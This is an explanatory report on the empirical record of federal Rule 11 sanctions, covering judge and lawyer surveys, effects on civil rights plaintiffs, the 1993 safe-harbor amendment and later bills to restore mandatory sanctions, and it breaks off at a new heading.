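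The judges were also poor at predicting each other's rulings. They tended to assume their colleagues would rule as they had, and generally underestimated how often other judges would grant sanctions. Lawyers deciding how much to investigate before filing probably could not predict the rulings any better.

The experiment probably exaggerates the disagreement in everyday practice. Cases that lead to published opinions are likely to be closer than most, and the judges had applied the new standard for only about two years. But the Arizona figures come from the end of the decade, so experience had not removed the differences.

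Appeals corrected some of the inconsistency but added more litigation. Among published appellate opinions on Rule 11 from 1984 through 1989, 20% reversed a sanction and 31% upheld one, so sanctions failed in about two of every five opinions that either reversed or upheld them. Courts may publish reversals more readily, which would inflate the figure. In the five districts, where the Federal Judicial Center saw a high level of agreement, appeals courts had reversed only four sanctions but upheld only eight, and 39 of the 85 appeals were still undecided.

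In about 13 of the 69 published reversals, the appeals court found that the sanctioned claim or defense was correct. Such cases were rare, but they are the clearest evidence that the objective standard could penalize a sound filing. The Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *Cooter & Gell* made reversals harder by requiring appeals courts to defer to the trial judge. That may reduce the number of appeals, but it does not make trial judges' decisions more consistent with each other.

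### Was the burden worth it?

Of the 452 judges who gave an opinion, 72% said the benefits of Rule 11 outweighed the time it took them. A fifth of all the judges surveyed could not say. Some supporters qualified their answers with comments such as "barely" and "not by much". One judge who had cut back on sanctions wrote that granting a motion could turn into "a separate mini-trial".

The survey question covered only judges' time, although lawyers and their clients did most of the work on sanctions disputes. Wiggins and Willging excluded the parties' costs from their study, so the survey weighs the rule's benefits against only the smaller part of its burden.

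A rough calculation suggests how large the missing part could be. In the five districts, litigants filed about 1,200 sanctions motions and 850 sets of opposing papers. If each took five hours, which is a guess, at $150 an hour, the parties spent about $1.5 million, or $28 for every civil case filed. That is more than twice the roughly $12 a case that judges ordered in sanctions payments. The two sums would be equal if each set of papers took a little over two hours. The calculation leaves out hearings and appeals.

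These disputes could still have been worthwhile if the threat of sanctions had prevented enough groundless filings, but the judges rated that effect as slight to moderate. The Advisory Committee reviewed the evidence in 1991 and judged the criticisms of the rule "frequently exaggerated" but "not without some merit". It found that litigants and courts had spent significant time on motions that mostly failed. It set out to reduce the number of motions, although 80% of the judges who answered had wanted to keep the rule as it was.

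## Did the rule discourage legitimate claims?

In a 1991 survey, nearly one in five federal litigators said that in the past year they had turned away a client, or advised one to settle or not to sue, mainly because of Rule 11. Some of the claims they gave up were probably sound, but nobody knows how many. Critics thought civil rights plaintiffs had suffered most. Court files show that these plaintiffs were accused of breaking the rule more often than most other litigants, but that judges rarely if ever punished their lawyers for a genuine attempt to change the law.

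### A loss that leaves no record

Reported cases cannot include claims that nobody brought, as Belsky points out in *Frivolous Filings and the Penalty of Sanctions* (1992). Even a researcher who learned of such a claim would have to judge its merits before deciding whether the rule had deterred a frivolous claim or chilled a legitimate one.

Many claims are hard to classify as legitimate or groundless, even with full information. Suppose Rule 11 leads lawyers to drop 100 claims, each with a 10% chance of winning. About ten would have won, but nobody could have said in advance which ten. Whether the rule deterred 100 weak claims or discouraged ten good ones depends on how weak a claim must be to count as groundless.

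The cases that lawyers file can also mislead researchers. Hubbard (2011) explains in *The Problem of Measuring Legal Change* that when courts start deciding cases differently, parties change which cases they file and settle. If the 1983 rule had scared lawyers away from new legal theories, later case files would contain few such theories and few sanctions for raising them. Sanctions would also be rare if judges had tolerated such theories. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers had to ask lawyers what they had decided not to file.

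### What lawyers gave up

Lawrence Marshall, Herbert Kritzer and Frances Kahn Zemans surveyed lawyers in the spring of 1991 for the American Judicature Society, a group concerned with how courts are run. They took the names of lead lawyers from case dockets in 11 federal districts, in three of the federal courts' regional circuits, and left out lawyers for the federal government. They sent a 12-page questionnaire to 4,496 lawyers with a letter from the circuit's chief judge, and 3,358 replied, or almost 75%. Tobias (1994), in *Some Realism About Empiricism*, calls their work the most comprehensive empirical study of Rule 11 ever performed, although he disputes some of its claims.

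Kritzer and Zemans later analyzed the answers of 2,421 of these lawyers, who did their federal work in only one of the 11 districts.

| Experience in the previous 12 months | Share of lawyers |
|---|---|
| Had a case in which the judge imposed a Rule 11 sanction | 7.7% |
| Had a case in which someone formally proposed sanctions but the judge imposed none | 23.3% |
| Had a case with a warning or reference to the rule in court, but no formal request | 23.6% |
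| Had a case in which a lawyer raised a violation only outside court | 34.3% |
| Changed course for fear of sanctions, though nobody had mentioned the rule | 29.7% |
| Turned away a client, or advised one to settle or not to sue, mainly because of the rule | 18.3% |

The 29.7% who changed course did so in different ways. The question's examples included doing more research, leaving out a claim or defense, and filing in state court instead. The rule's drafters wanted lawyers to do more research, and filing in state court only moves the claim to another court.

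The 18.3% comes closer to measuring chilling. It counts lawyers who said yes to any of four questions. The first asked whether the lawyer had advised a client not to pursue a lawsuit "that you thought had some merit". The others asked about advising a client to settle to avoid a suit that would be hard to defend, refusing a paying client, and refusing a client who could not pay. Only the first question mentions merit, so the figure would include a lawyer who had merely refused one hopeless case.

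*The Case Against the Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2011* (Hoffman, 2011), a critique of a bill to bring back mandatory sanctions, cites the survey as showing that nearly 20% of lawyers had grown warier of bringing meritorious cases. If that figure comes from the same four questions, it overstates what the lawyers reported. But the survey could also have missed some of the chilling effect. It counted lawyers, so a lawyer who turned away ten clients with good claims counted once. The researchers also found the lawyers through federal dockets, so they could not reach anyone who had given up federal cases altogether.

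### The gap between plaintiffs and defendants

Plaintiffs had more to fear from the rule than defendants did. In the five districts where the Federal Judicial Center examined case files, 747 motions and orders targeted the plaintiff's side and 467 the defendant's. Judges sanctioned the plaintiff's side 153 times and the defendant's side 41 times. They imposed a sanction in 27% to 36% of their rulings on plaintiffs, depending on the district, but in only 5% to 23% of their rulings on defendants. The gap was widest in Arizona, where the rates were 35% for plaintiffs and 5% for defendants.

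This is partly because a complaint has to set out a whole case, while a defendant can often just deny it. A judge who dismisses a complaint has also just studied its weaknesses. One judge told the Center that lawyers were "not objecting enough" to blanket denials, which suggests that some careless defendants escaped sanctions because nobody objected.

Another reason for the gap is that many of the people judges sanctioned had no lawyer. The Center found that 22 of the 54 targets in civil rights cases were unrepresented, and 21 of those 22 were plaintiffs. Some of the gap therefore reflects laypeople's ignorance of the law and reveals little about how judges treated plaintiffs' lawyers.

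Published opinions seem to show an even larger gap, but the usual figures are easy to misread. Hoffman cites a 1988 count of 680 cases by Georgene Vairo, a law professor who wrote a leading treatise on Rule 11. It found violations by plaintiffs in 46.9% and by defendants in 10.9%. These appear to be percentages of all 680 cases, because they add up to 57.8%, the share of all cases with a violation. Plaintiffs were the target in 536 cases. If defendants were the target in the other 144, judges found violations in about 60% of the cases against plaintiffs and 51% of those against defendants. Plaintiffs in that sample therefore fared worse mainly because they were accused far more often.

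The Advisory Committee conceded in 1991 that the rule, together with other rules, had affected plaintiffs more often and more severely than defendants. Plaintiffs may have filed more groundless papers, so the difference alone does not prove judges were unfair. But it gave plaintiffs' lawyers more reason than defendants' lawyers to drop a doubtful point.

### Civil rights cases

The sharpest criticism concerned civil rights suits, in which people typically accuse an employer of discrimination or an official of violating their constitutional rights. These plaintiffs often have little money, and their cases have produced much of the law that now protects them. The Federal Judicial Center compared civil rights plaintiffs with other litigants.

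| | Arizona | District of Columbia | Northern Georgia | Eastern Michigan | Western Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights cases with Rule 11 activity (estimate) | 6.9% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Contract cases with Rule 11 activity (estimate) | 3.4% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Rulings on civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers that imposed a sanction | 7% | 12% | 17% | 26% | 23% |
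| Rulings on all other litigants that imposed a sanction | 28% | 22% | 28% | 32% | 33% |

In every district except the District of Columbia, civil rights cases were at least about twice as likely as contract cases to involve a sanctions dispute. Yet in every district, judges were less likely to sanction civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers than other litigants. The Center concluded there was little evidence of disproportionate treatment. But the numbers are small. Arizona's 7% represents a single sanction, and the five districts together had only 26.

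In *Environmental Litigation and Rule 11*, Tobias (1992) nevertheless wrote that in numerous districts civil rights plaintiffs were nearly three times more likely to be sanctioned than other litigants. Both statements can be true, because the Federal Judicial Center's percentages are shares of rulings rather than of all cases filed. The counts in its full report work out to one sanction for every 95 civil rights cases filed and one for every 337 other cases.

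More than half of the civil rights sanctions were against defendants or people without lawyers. The 26 against plaintiffs with lawyers still amount to one for every 208 civil rights cases, about 1.6 times the rate for all litigants in other cases. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many of the other cases are routine, such as suits to recover unpaid student loans, and may leave little to dispute.

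So a lawyer who took a civil rights case ran a somewhat higher risk of a sanction than the shares of rulings suggest. The shares also support the critics in another way, because judges imposed sanctions in only 7% to 26% of their rulings on these plaintiffs. Much of the time that civil rights lawyers spent on Rule 11 therefore went to answering accusations that failed.

### What the sanctioned lawyers had argued

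Willging read the files of all 54 civil rights cases with sanctions to see whether judges had punished reasonable arguments. In cases where the sanctioned side had a lawyer, judges most often objected to poor legal research. It was the sole reason in 20 of the 34 findings that the Federal Judicial Center lists. Poor factual investigation was the sole reason in six, and four involved both.

Willging summarized several of the cases so that readers could judge for themselves. He found *Shine-Lagow v. Shine* (1987) more persuasive than most. In that case, a divorced woman in Texas wanted permission to move her children to another county. Her former husband, a state legislator, delayed the case under a law that gave legislators almost automatic postponements. After a state appeals court refused to help her, she sued in federal court, arguing that the law denied her a fair procedure and interfered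 with her right to remarry and raise a family. She also sued two state judges, "with great hesitancy, if not regret", because she thought an effective order had to bind them, but she sought no money from them.

The federal judge ruled that the plaintiff should first have used every remedy in the state courts, as an appeals court decision required. Because her side had missed that decision, the judge ordered a payment of $1,500 to the state judges, but refused to award anything to the former husband. The argument about the postponement law was not frivolous on its face. Her lawyers' mistake was to overlook the decision, when they could have cited it and argued for an exception.

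*Hopkins v. City of Sierra Vista* (1989), from Arizona, was more typical. A man sued the police for entering his apartment after an anonymous caller reported that a woman was being beaten there. The officers had heard furniture moving and knew of earlier domestic disturbances involving him. The judge ordered him and his lawyer to pay $6,000 for inadequate legal research. On reconsideration, the judge canceled the lawyer's share to avoid a chilling effect on civil rights lawyers, but still made the client pay under a separate fee-shifting law.

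Willging concluded in the Federal Judicial Center's summary that "no good faith arguments for changes in the law were sanctioned". The full report is slightly more cautious, saying there were "few, if any" such cases. The sanctioned lawyers had ignored or not known of the decisions against them, and had not presented their arguments as attempts to change the law. This is good evidence that a civil rights lawyer who found the contrary decisions and openly challenged them was fairly safe in these five courts.

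However, this is one person's reading of the Center's files, which begin in 1987. Hoffman says the treatment of civil rights plaintiffs was most unequal in the first five years after the 1983 amendment, and the files cover only the end of that period. Willging also had no way to examine claims that lawyers had been afraid to file.

The Center also asked judges whether Rule 11 had impeded the development of the law. Only 5% of the 503 who answered thought it had. One of them suspected that lawyers had become unwilling to push for new doctrines but added, "I am not in a position to prove this". Most judges couldn't have proved it either, since a lawyer who drops a novel claim has no reason to tell a judge. The Center acknowledged that lawyers might see the matter differently.

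### The critics' case

The critics argued that the rule did harm mostly through the threat of sanctions. A civil rights lawyer who defeats a sanctions motion has still spent hours defending their conduct, perhaps for a client who cannot pay. In the survey that Kritzer and Zemans analyzed, three times as many lawyers had been in a case where a request for sanctions failed as in one where a request succeeded, and more than a third had seen an accusation made only outside court. Willging's evidence covers none of these threats because he read only cases in which judges imposed sanctions.

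Most sanctions were payments toward the opponent's legal fees, and a civil rights plaintiff's opponent was often a government body or a company with expensive lawyers. In *Rule 11 and Civil Rights Litigation*, Tobias (1989) argued that judges needed to allow for these plaintiffs' limited resources and the nature of their suits. He concluded that the risks and costs of getting judges to do so outweighed the rule's value in such cases. He preferred to severely curtail enforcement, or to amend or repeal the rule.

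Another objection is that some plaintiffs cannot investigate before they sue, because the defendant has the evidence. Hoffman illustrates this with *Johnson v. United States* (1986), a suit against the federal government over a federal employee's sexual assault of an infant. Two appeals judges faulted the complaint for stating no facts suggesting that the employee had committed earlier offenses that the government should have noticed. The third judge, Pratt, replied that those facts would be in the employee's personnel file, which an outsider could see only through discovery. He concluded that plaintiffs could not get the information they needed to sue without first suing.

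The Center's data seem to weaken this objection, since judges rarely cited poor factual investigation alone when they sanctioned the represented side in a civil rights case. But a lawyer who could not get the facts might well have declined the case, and the data would not show that. The Advisory Committee accepted that the rule had "occasionally" created problems for parties who needed discovery or wanted to argue for new law. For this reason, the 1993 amendment allowed parties to allege facts still awaiting evidence.

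Hindsight added to the risk because judges often decided on sanctions after rejecting the claim, when its flaws were plain. The 1983 note told judges to avoid hindsight, but Charles Yablon, a law professor whom Hoffman quotes, compared the judge to a reader who already knows how a mystery ends. Facts that look decisive after the claim has failed may have seemed unremarkable when the lawyer filed it.

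Melissa Nelken, who surveyed lawyers and judges in Northern California, thought the harm went well beyond civil rights. In a 1990 study that Tobias quotes, she reported that lawyers in many kinds of practice had become less willing to argue for new law.

### Little sign of harm in environmental cases

Tobias found very little sign that Rule 11 had discouraged environmental lawsuits, which suggests that it did not discourage ambitious lawsuits of every kind. Environmental cases often challenge the government, and they have helped to develop public law in other fields. He counted only 14 published opinions applying Rule 11 in environmental cases after August 1983, compared with his estimate of about 500 in civil rights cases. Trial judges found violations by environmental plaintiffs in five of the 14, appeals courts reversed two of those findings, and nobody had to pay a large sum.

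Published opinions are a poor guide to what happens in court, and the totals depend partly on how many suits of each kind people bring. Tobias also defined environmental litigation narrowly, leaving out most disputes between private parties. He did look at informal hints and threats, and found somewhat more of these, but concluded that they had not deterred people from suing or from pursuing their cases vigorously.

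This finding is significant because Tobias was one of the rule's leading critics and had argued that it chilled civil rights suits. His findings and Nelken's can both be true, since lawyers can keep filing suits while making more cautious arguments in them. But his findings suggest that the effect depended on who was suing. Tobias notes that some environmental groups had several million members and comparatively large budgets, and his category also includes suits by the government. Such plaintiffs can survive a sanctions motion that would badly hurt a lawyer working alone. They may also need less from the defendant's files, because much of the evidence about a dam or a logging plan is already public.

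### Why an uncertain standard can make careful people do too much

Under the objective standard, lawyers could not be sure what a particular judge would think reasonable. Belsky lists open questions such as whether judges should measure legal research by a local or a national standard, and whether a lawyer could base an argument on a decision from another state's courts. A judge reluctant to disturb precedent might also dismiss as frivolous an argument that a bolder judge would welcome.

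Suppose the average judge requires ten hours of checking, but individual judges' requirements are spread evenly between five and fifteen hours. An hour costs the lawyer $150, and the sanction is $5,000. If every judge required exactly ten hours, she would do ten. With the spread, each hour from the sixth to the fifteenth cuts her risk of being sanctioned by ten percentage points, which is worth $500, so she does all fifteen. The last five hours are more than the average judge thinks necessary, and the lawyer's client or firm pays for them.

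Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect when penalties are small. With a sanction of $2,000, the lawyer would still spend ten hours if she knew that ten were enough, because they cost only $1,500. But satisfying the strictest judge would cost $2,250, more than the sanction, so she may as well do nothing. The median payments in the five districts, between $1,000 and $3,776, were not clearly large enough to produce overcompliance on their own, but they could have been when combined with the fear of a public reprimand.

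More checking does not help much when the doubt is about the law, because research can't reveal how a judge will react to a new theory. The only sure protection is to turn the case down. Suppose a lawyer expects to earn $400 from a sound but novel claim that is worth $20,000 to the client on average. If one judge in ten would impose a $5,000 sanction, the expected penalty is $500, which is more than she would earn, so she refuses the case despite its value to the client. A lawyer who could not afford to lose $5,000 would refuse even at a lower risk.

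Some of the evidence fits this account. Judges in the same court imposed sanctions at very different rates, and judges in Kassin's experiment disagreed about identical cases, so the uncertainty was real. The rule seems to have hardly deterred the well-funded plaintiffs in Tobias's environmental cases, as the theory predicts for people who can absorb a loss.

Kritzer and Zemans give figures for 11 districts. In districts where more lawyers had been in a case with a sanction, more had also changed course as a precaution. The correlation is about 0.6 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). But the correlation between sanctions and turning away work is only about 0.1. In Northern Mississippi, 29.2% of lawyers had given up a case or client, though their experience of sanctions was average. In Central California, where sanctions were more common, only 13.3% had. Districts still differed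 in this respect after Kritzer and Zemans adjusted for the lawyers' type of practice, usual side and experience.

Lawyers thus seem to have adjusted their preparation to the local risk of sanctions, but that risk does not seem to explain why they turned away work. They may have feared an unpredictable penalty, or lawyers in some districts may have received more bad claims. Eleven districts are too few to show which explanation is right.

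Willging's reading of the files fits the theory less well. If judges mostly punished lawyers who had missed controlling decisions, thorough research was good protection, and the standard was more predictable for careful lawyers than the critics believed. But lawyers in the 1980s didn't have this study and had to rely on published opinions and other lawyers' stories. Hoffman, citing Vairo, reports that civil rights plaintiffs were sanctioned more than 70% of the time when someone sought sanctions, a figure that apparently comes from reported opinions. In the case files, judges imposed sanctions in 32% of their rulings on sanctions in civil rights cases, and less often when the target was a represented plaintiff. A lawyer who judged the risk by published opinions would have greatly overestimated it, and could have turned away claims that most judges would not have sanctioned.

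## What changed when sanctions became optional in 1993?

After sanctions became optional in December 1993, Rule 11 disputes became much less common in court, and few judges or lawyers thought groundless filings had increased. Mandatory sanctions therefore probably prevented fewer bad filings than their supporters believed. But the amendment changed several things at once, and no federal court kept the old rule for comparison.

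### What else changed

Besides making sanctions optional, the amendment gave signers 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged paper and sent most of the money from sanctions to the court. It also made accusations harder to bring. The new text, reprinted in Parness's *Disciplinary Referrals Under New Federal Civil Rule 11*, requires lawyers to make a motion for sanctions separately from any other motion, so they can no longer just add a paragraph to a motion to dismiss. The judge may also order whoever loses the sanctions motion to pay the winner's costs of arguing it. The amendment removed discovery papers from the rule altogether, which would have reduced the number of disputes even if lawyers had behaved as before.

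Parness expected fewer motions, more inquiries started by judges and more referrals of lawyers to disciplinary authorities. He also noted that the Advisory Committee never explained why a fine paid to the court should deter better than a payment to the opponent. He guessed that the drafters thought the prospect of recovering legal fees had led to too many motions, and that they trusted judges to notice serious violations without an injured party's help.

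Other parts of the law also changed after 1993. *Comments on the Proposed Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2011, H.R. 966* (New York County Lawyers' Association, 2011) lists several developments that helped defendants, including closer scrutiny of expert witnesses, new limits on securities suits and a 2009 Supreme Court decision that required complaints to contain more convincing facts. Cooper (2011), in *Iqbal's Retro Revolution*, argues that the 2009 decision brought back something much like the Rule 11 regime of 1983 to 1993. If so, judges now reject at the outset some of the claims that mandatory sanctions once discouraged, and the best evidence on the 1993 amendment comes from its first 15 years, before that decision.

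### Fewer disputes reached the courts

Yablon (2004), in *Hindsight, Regret, and Safe Harbors in Rule 11 Litigation*, counted the federal trial court opinions in a legal database that mentioned sanctions within ten words of "Rule 11". The count averaged 530 a year from 1988 to 1992, then fell from 501 in 1993 to 387 in 1994 and to 251 by 2002. The search also picked up opinions that mentioned the rule only in passing, both before and after the amendment. Yablon also checked whether lawyers had begun making similar motions under the separate certification rule for discovery, and found no more than two cases in any year.

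Sanctions motions also fell in Chicago, according to early reports. A large law firm there found 34% fewer in the first year, and a judge who used to hear dozens of Rule 11 cases a year had received no motions since the change. Chicago had produced an unusually large share of the published opinions under the old rule, so the drop there may have been steeper than elsewhere.

The count kept falling for years after the initial drop, perhaps because lawyers learned only gradually that the motions were no longer worth filing. Other causes could have contributed, and Yablon did not adjust for the number of cases filed.

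Court records also miss any dispute that now ends within the 21 days. The accuser has to write and serve a full motion, and the accused has to decide how to respond, but the judge never sees the motion if the accused gives in. The number of disputes therefore probably fell by less than court records suggest. Yablon considered whether threats had continued where judges couldn't see them, but accepted observers' reports that tactical motions had really declined.

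Yablon thinks smaller awards explain only part of the decline, because lawyers also enjoy having a judge declare the other side's case baseless. He thinks timing matters more. Under the 1983 rule, an opponent could wait to ask for sanctions until the judge had rejected a claim. The opponent must now serve the motion while the signer can still withdraw the claim, so courts refuse motions that come after the ruling.

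This reduces the problem of hindsight, which had added to the risk of sanctions under the old rule. In a 1975 experiment that Yablon describes, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that a particular side had won or that the war had ended in stalemate, and told others nothing about the result. Being told an outcome raised people's estimates of its likelihood by 6 to 44 percentage points. A later study of 167 federal judges found that they were also susceptible to this bias.

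Yablon concludes that judges are less likely to call a claim baseless before they have rejected it, which makes weak accusations less worthwhile. Comparing rulings on similar claims before and after 1993 would test this more directly.

The amendment did less to make judges consistent with each other. Armour (1997), in *Rethinking Judicial Discretion*, observes that it gave judges almost absolute discretion not to impose a sanction, so two judges can treat the same doubtful filing differently and both act within their powers. Armour proposes that judges treat a claim as not frivolous if they think another judge might reasonably refuse to sanction it.

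### What judges and lawyers saw by 1995

The larger question is whether lawyers filed more groundless papers once the threat of sanctions had weakened. About eighteen months after the amendment took effect, Shapard, Cort and colleagues put this question to judges who had served under the old rule and lawyers with recent federal civil cases (*Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*). They did not choose lawyers from types of case that rarely involve Rule 11, such as prisoners' suits.

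| | Judges | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundless litigation is a larger problem since the amendment | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| The problem is the same | 68% | 31% | 53% |
| The problem is smaller | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| There has never been a problem | 3% | 30% | 5% |
| Support the safe harbor | 70% | 80% | 61% |
| Want a sanction for every violation | 22% | 24% | 27% |
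| Want more deterrence, even if it costs some good filings | 32% | 11% | 37% |
| Would leave the rule as it is | 52% | 41% | 37% |
| Want fewer good filings deterred, even if more groundless ones get through | 7% | 27% | 12% |

The answers from defendants' lawyers are the most informative. These lawyers see groundless complaints that plaintiffs withdraw before a judge notices them, and they had the most to gain from calling the new rule too weak. Yet only 10% thought the problem had grown, and slightly more thought it had shrunk. Most supported the safe harbor, and only about a quarter wanted sanctions to be mandatory again.

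Judges rated groundless litigation a bigger problem in 1995 than in 1990. In 1995, 40% called it a moderate or larger problem, whereas in 1990 three-quarters had called it small or nonexistent. The 1990 survey covered only cases in which both sides had lawyers, which may explain part of the gap. Most judges reported no change when Shapard and colleagues asked about it directly, but eighteen months was a short time to notice one.

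The last three rows of the table come from a question that let respondents choose more deterrence with the loss of some good filings, less chilling with more groundless papers, or no change to the rule. Nearly a third of judges chose more deterrence, but more than half preferred to leave the rule alone. The lawyers mostly favored their own clients' interests. Only 11% of plaintiffs' lawyers wanted more deterrence on those terms, but they were also best placed to know which good claims would go unfiled.

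Judges were more divided over what a signature should certify. About 40% wanted to keep the provision that lets a signer allege facts that later evidence would probably support, while 38% wanted to require evidence for every factual claim at filing.

### Ten years later

The Federal Judicial Center surveyed judges again in the winter of 2004–2005, when Congress was considering a return to mandatory sanctions. *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views* (Rauma and Willging, 2005) describes the results. The survey went to a random sample of 200 judges appointed before 1992 and another of 200 appointed later. Replies came from 278 of the 400. The questionnaire covered only cases in which the plaintiff had a lawyer.

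| Judges' views | 1995 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Groundless litigation is a moderate or larger problem | 40% | 15% |
| Support the safe harbor | 70% | 86% |
| Want a sanction for every violation | 22% | 9% |
| Want every sanction to include the opponent's legal fees | 15% | 15% |
| Want compensation to be one purpose of sanctions | 66% | 55% |
| Would leave the rule as it is | 52% | 81% |
| Want more deterrence, even if it costs some good filings | 32% | 13% |

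Most of the judges supported the safe harbor (85% in the report's summary, 86% in its detailed results). Most opposed requiring a sanction for every violation (91%) and making fee awards mandatory (84%). When Rauma and Willging asked which version of the rule they preferred, 87% chose the current one, 5% the 1983 version and 4% the version in the bill then before Congress.

The answers of judges appointed before 1992 carry more weight because the newer judges had little or no experience of the old rule. Of the earlier appointees, 83% preferred the current rule and 7% preferred the 1983 version. About 45% said the safe harbor had reduced Rule 11 activity in their courts, 29% saw no change, 5% saw an increase, and the rest could not say. They were also less worried about groundless litigation than the judges in the 1995 survey, and 21% called it a moderate or larger problem.

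Judges may like whatever rule they are used to. In 1990, 80% of judges who gave an opinion wanted to keep the mandatory version, and in 2005 nearly the same share thought the optional version was just right. The 2005 questionnaire also came with a letter from the chair of the Advisory Committee, which had drafted the current rule. Judges' approval is therefore weaker evidence than their reports that groundless litigation had not grown. Only 7% of all the judges said it had become a larger problem, and 19% said a smaller one.

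More than half of the judges wanted compensation to be a purpose of sanctions, but few wanted to make fee awards compulsory. Rauma and Willging infer that most of those who favored compensation wanted it only in some cases, and not necessarily as legal fees. Willging had found in 1988 that large compensatory awards were the main cause of side disputes, so the judges may have wanted to compensate injured opponents without encouraging more of these disputes.

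### A free exit for careless filers

Justice Scalia dissented when the Supreme Court sent the 1993 amendment to Congress, calling the new rule "toothless". He predicted that unscrupulous litigants would file reckless papers "secure in the knowledge that they have nothing to lose".

The earlier example of when checking pays can illustrate his objection. An hour's search cost a lawyer $150 but saved her $225 on average by reducing her risk of a sanction. Now suppose she withdraws a claim whenever an opponent serves a sanctions motion. Only a judge acting without a motion can then penalize her, and judges started only about 5% of the sanctions disputes in the five districts studied in the late 1980s. If her risk falls to 5% of its earlier level, the search saves her about $11 on average, and she has no financial reason to do it.

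Yablon describes four kinds of people who file groundless claims. "Tricksters" know that a claim is worthless and hope to be paid to drop it, while "Don Quixotes" sue for a cause or out of delusion. Neither is likely to regret filing and withdraw, so both can still be sanctioned. "Slackers" haven't bothered to check their claims, and they can withdraw once someone points out the mistake. "Gamblers" file several long shots and drop the ones that fail, so they benefit most from the safe harbor. Yablon accepts this because some long shots turn out to have merit.

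The surveys suggest that such filings did not become noticeably more common, even though the financial reason for checking had nearly disappeared. The threat of a sanction may never have been the main reason lawyers checked. The average expected penalty in the late 1980s was only a few dollars per case filed, and a lawyer who has to abandon a claim still loses time and must explain the mistake to a client.

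Critics have a stronger argument about the opponent's losses. An opponent who has already spent money answering a careless claim recovers none of it under Rule 11 if the signer withdraws the claim in time. The judge may not know about this loss, so surveys of judges can easily miss it.

### The bills to restore mandatory sanctions

Republicans in Congress soon tried to reverse the amendment. A 1995 bill, part of the party's "Contract with America", would have restored mandatory sanctions and abolished the safe harbor, but Congress enacted such a change only for securities suits. Another attempt followed in 1997. The House passed the first Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act in September 2004, but the Senate never voted on it. The House passed a new version by 228 votes to 184 in 2005, and Hoffman reports that the Senate again took no vote.

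The 2004 bill would also have suspended lawyers from practicing in a federal district for a year after three violations there. Only 11% of the judges in the 2005 survey knew they had encountered a lawyer with that many violations. Nearly half said their courts would need a new database to track violations. Forty percent expected the provision's cost to exceed its deterrent value, while 25% expected the reverse.

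Supporters of the 2011 version of the bill argued at a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives that a rule people can break without penalty loses much of its deterrent effect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a similar case, quoting Justice Scalia. The American Trucking Associations went further, according to The Trucker, and said the 1993 change had increased lawsuit abuse. The surveys give this last claim little support. The argument about deterrence is sound but limited, because judges did not always impose sanctions under the mandatory rule either.

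Opponents warned of a new wave of side disputes. The New York County Lawyers' Association also objected that Congress was bypassing the usual procedure for changing court rules and that mandatory penalties would reduce judges' independence.

The House passed at least one later version, H.R. 720 of the 2017–2018 Congress. Representative Mike Collins of Georgia introduced another on September 10, 2025. U.S. Congress' *Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2025* (2025) would again replace "may" with "shall" in the sentence on sanctions. In September 2026, the bill was still before the House Judiciary Committee, and all seven of its sponsors were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2025* (2025).

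### Did sanctions move elsewhere?

Some of the decline under Rule 11 may have occurred because courts sanctioned the same conduct under other powers. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, lets a court charge a lawyer personally for the extra costs of multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Courts also have inherent authority, which does not depend on any statute or rule, to punish people who abuse their procedures. Neither power has Rule 11's 21-day safe harbor.

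*Federal Judges Apply Sanctions for Improper Motion Practice* (Emanuel, 2001) describes two federal judges in New York who penalized lawyers under § 1927 for improper motions. Both chose not to use Rule 11, partly because the lawyers' opponents had been unable or had neglected to give 21 days' notice.

According to Hoffman, Hart (2004) found in *And the Chill Goes on* that courts imposed sanctions more often under these other powers after 1993. In the federal trial court in Manhattan, Hart counted slightly fewer than 200 motions under § 1927 and nearly twice as many under Rule 11 over the same period. Other sources of sanctions had thus become important, though Rule 11 motions were still more common than § 1927 motions. There is no matching count from before 1993, so we can't tell from these totals how many of the § 1927 motions would once have been Rule 11 motions.

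The other powers are imperfect substitutes because they require stronger proof of misconduct, as MoloLamken's *Sanctions Beyond Rule 11* explains. Kifer adds that courts disagree about how far § 1927 reaches. That statute applies to lawyers who vexatiously multiply proceedings, which hardly describes a lawyer who files a careless complaint and withdraws it on request. To the extent that judges turned to these powers, they were punishing aggravated misconduct more than simple failure to check. Judges can still start Rule 11 proceedings themselves against a careless signer, as some now do over citations invented by AI.

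Hoffman and Hart interpret this shift differently. Hoffman argues that courts can use their other powers to punish misconduct without a harsher Rule 11. Hart saw those powers as a continuing danger to civil rights plaintiffs, and had already argued in *Still Chilling After All These Years* (2002) that the amended rule still discouraged these plaintiffs.

The safe harbor could plausibly make it easier to frighten a cautious lawyer into giving up a claim, even while it makes weak motions less likely to succeed. A plaintiff's lawyer with a weak but possibly sound claim receives a sanctions motion and has 21 days to decide whether to withdraw the claim. Withdrawing does the lawyer little harm, though the client may lose a good case, and no judge reviews the decision.

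There is little data on whether Rule 11 still deterred good filings after 1993. In the 1995 survey, 27% of plaintiffs' lawyers wanted a rule that deterred fewer good filings, even if it allowed more groundless ones, which suggests that a sizable minority still thought the rule deterred too many. The New York County Lawyers' Association reports that civil rights suits were 11.4% of federal cases but 22.7% of those with sanctions, and that 31% of civil rights plaintiffs' lawyers had dropped a claim or defense they thought had potential merit. But it does not say when the underlying study was done, so these figures may describe the years before the amendment. In the 2005 survey, only 1% of judges thought the rule should do more to spare good filings, but judges rarely learn about claims that lawyers decided to abandon.

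### The mandatory rule that survived

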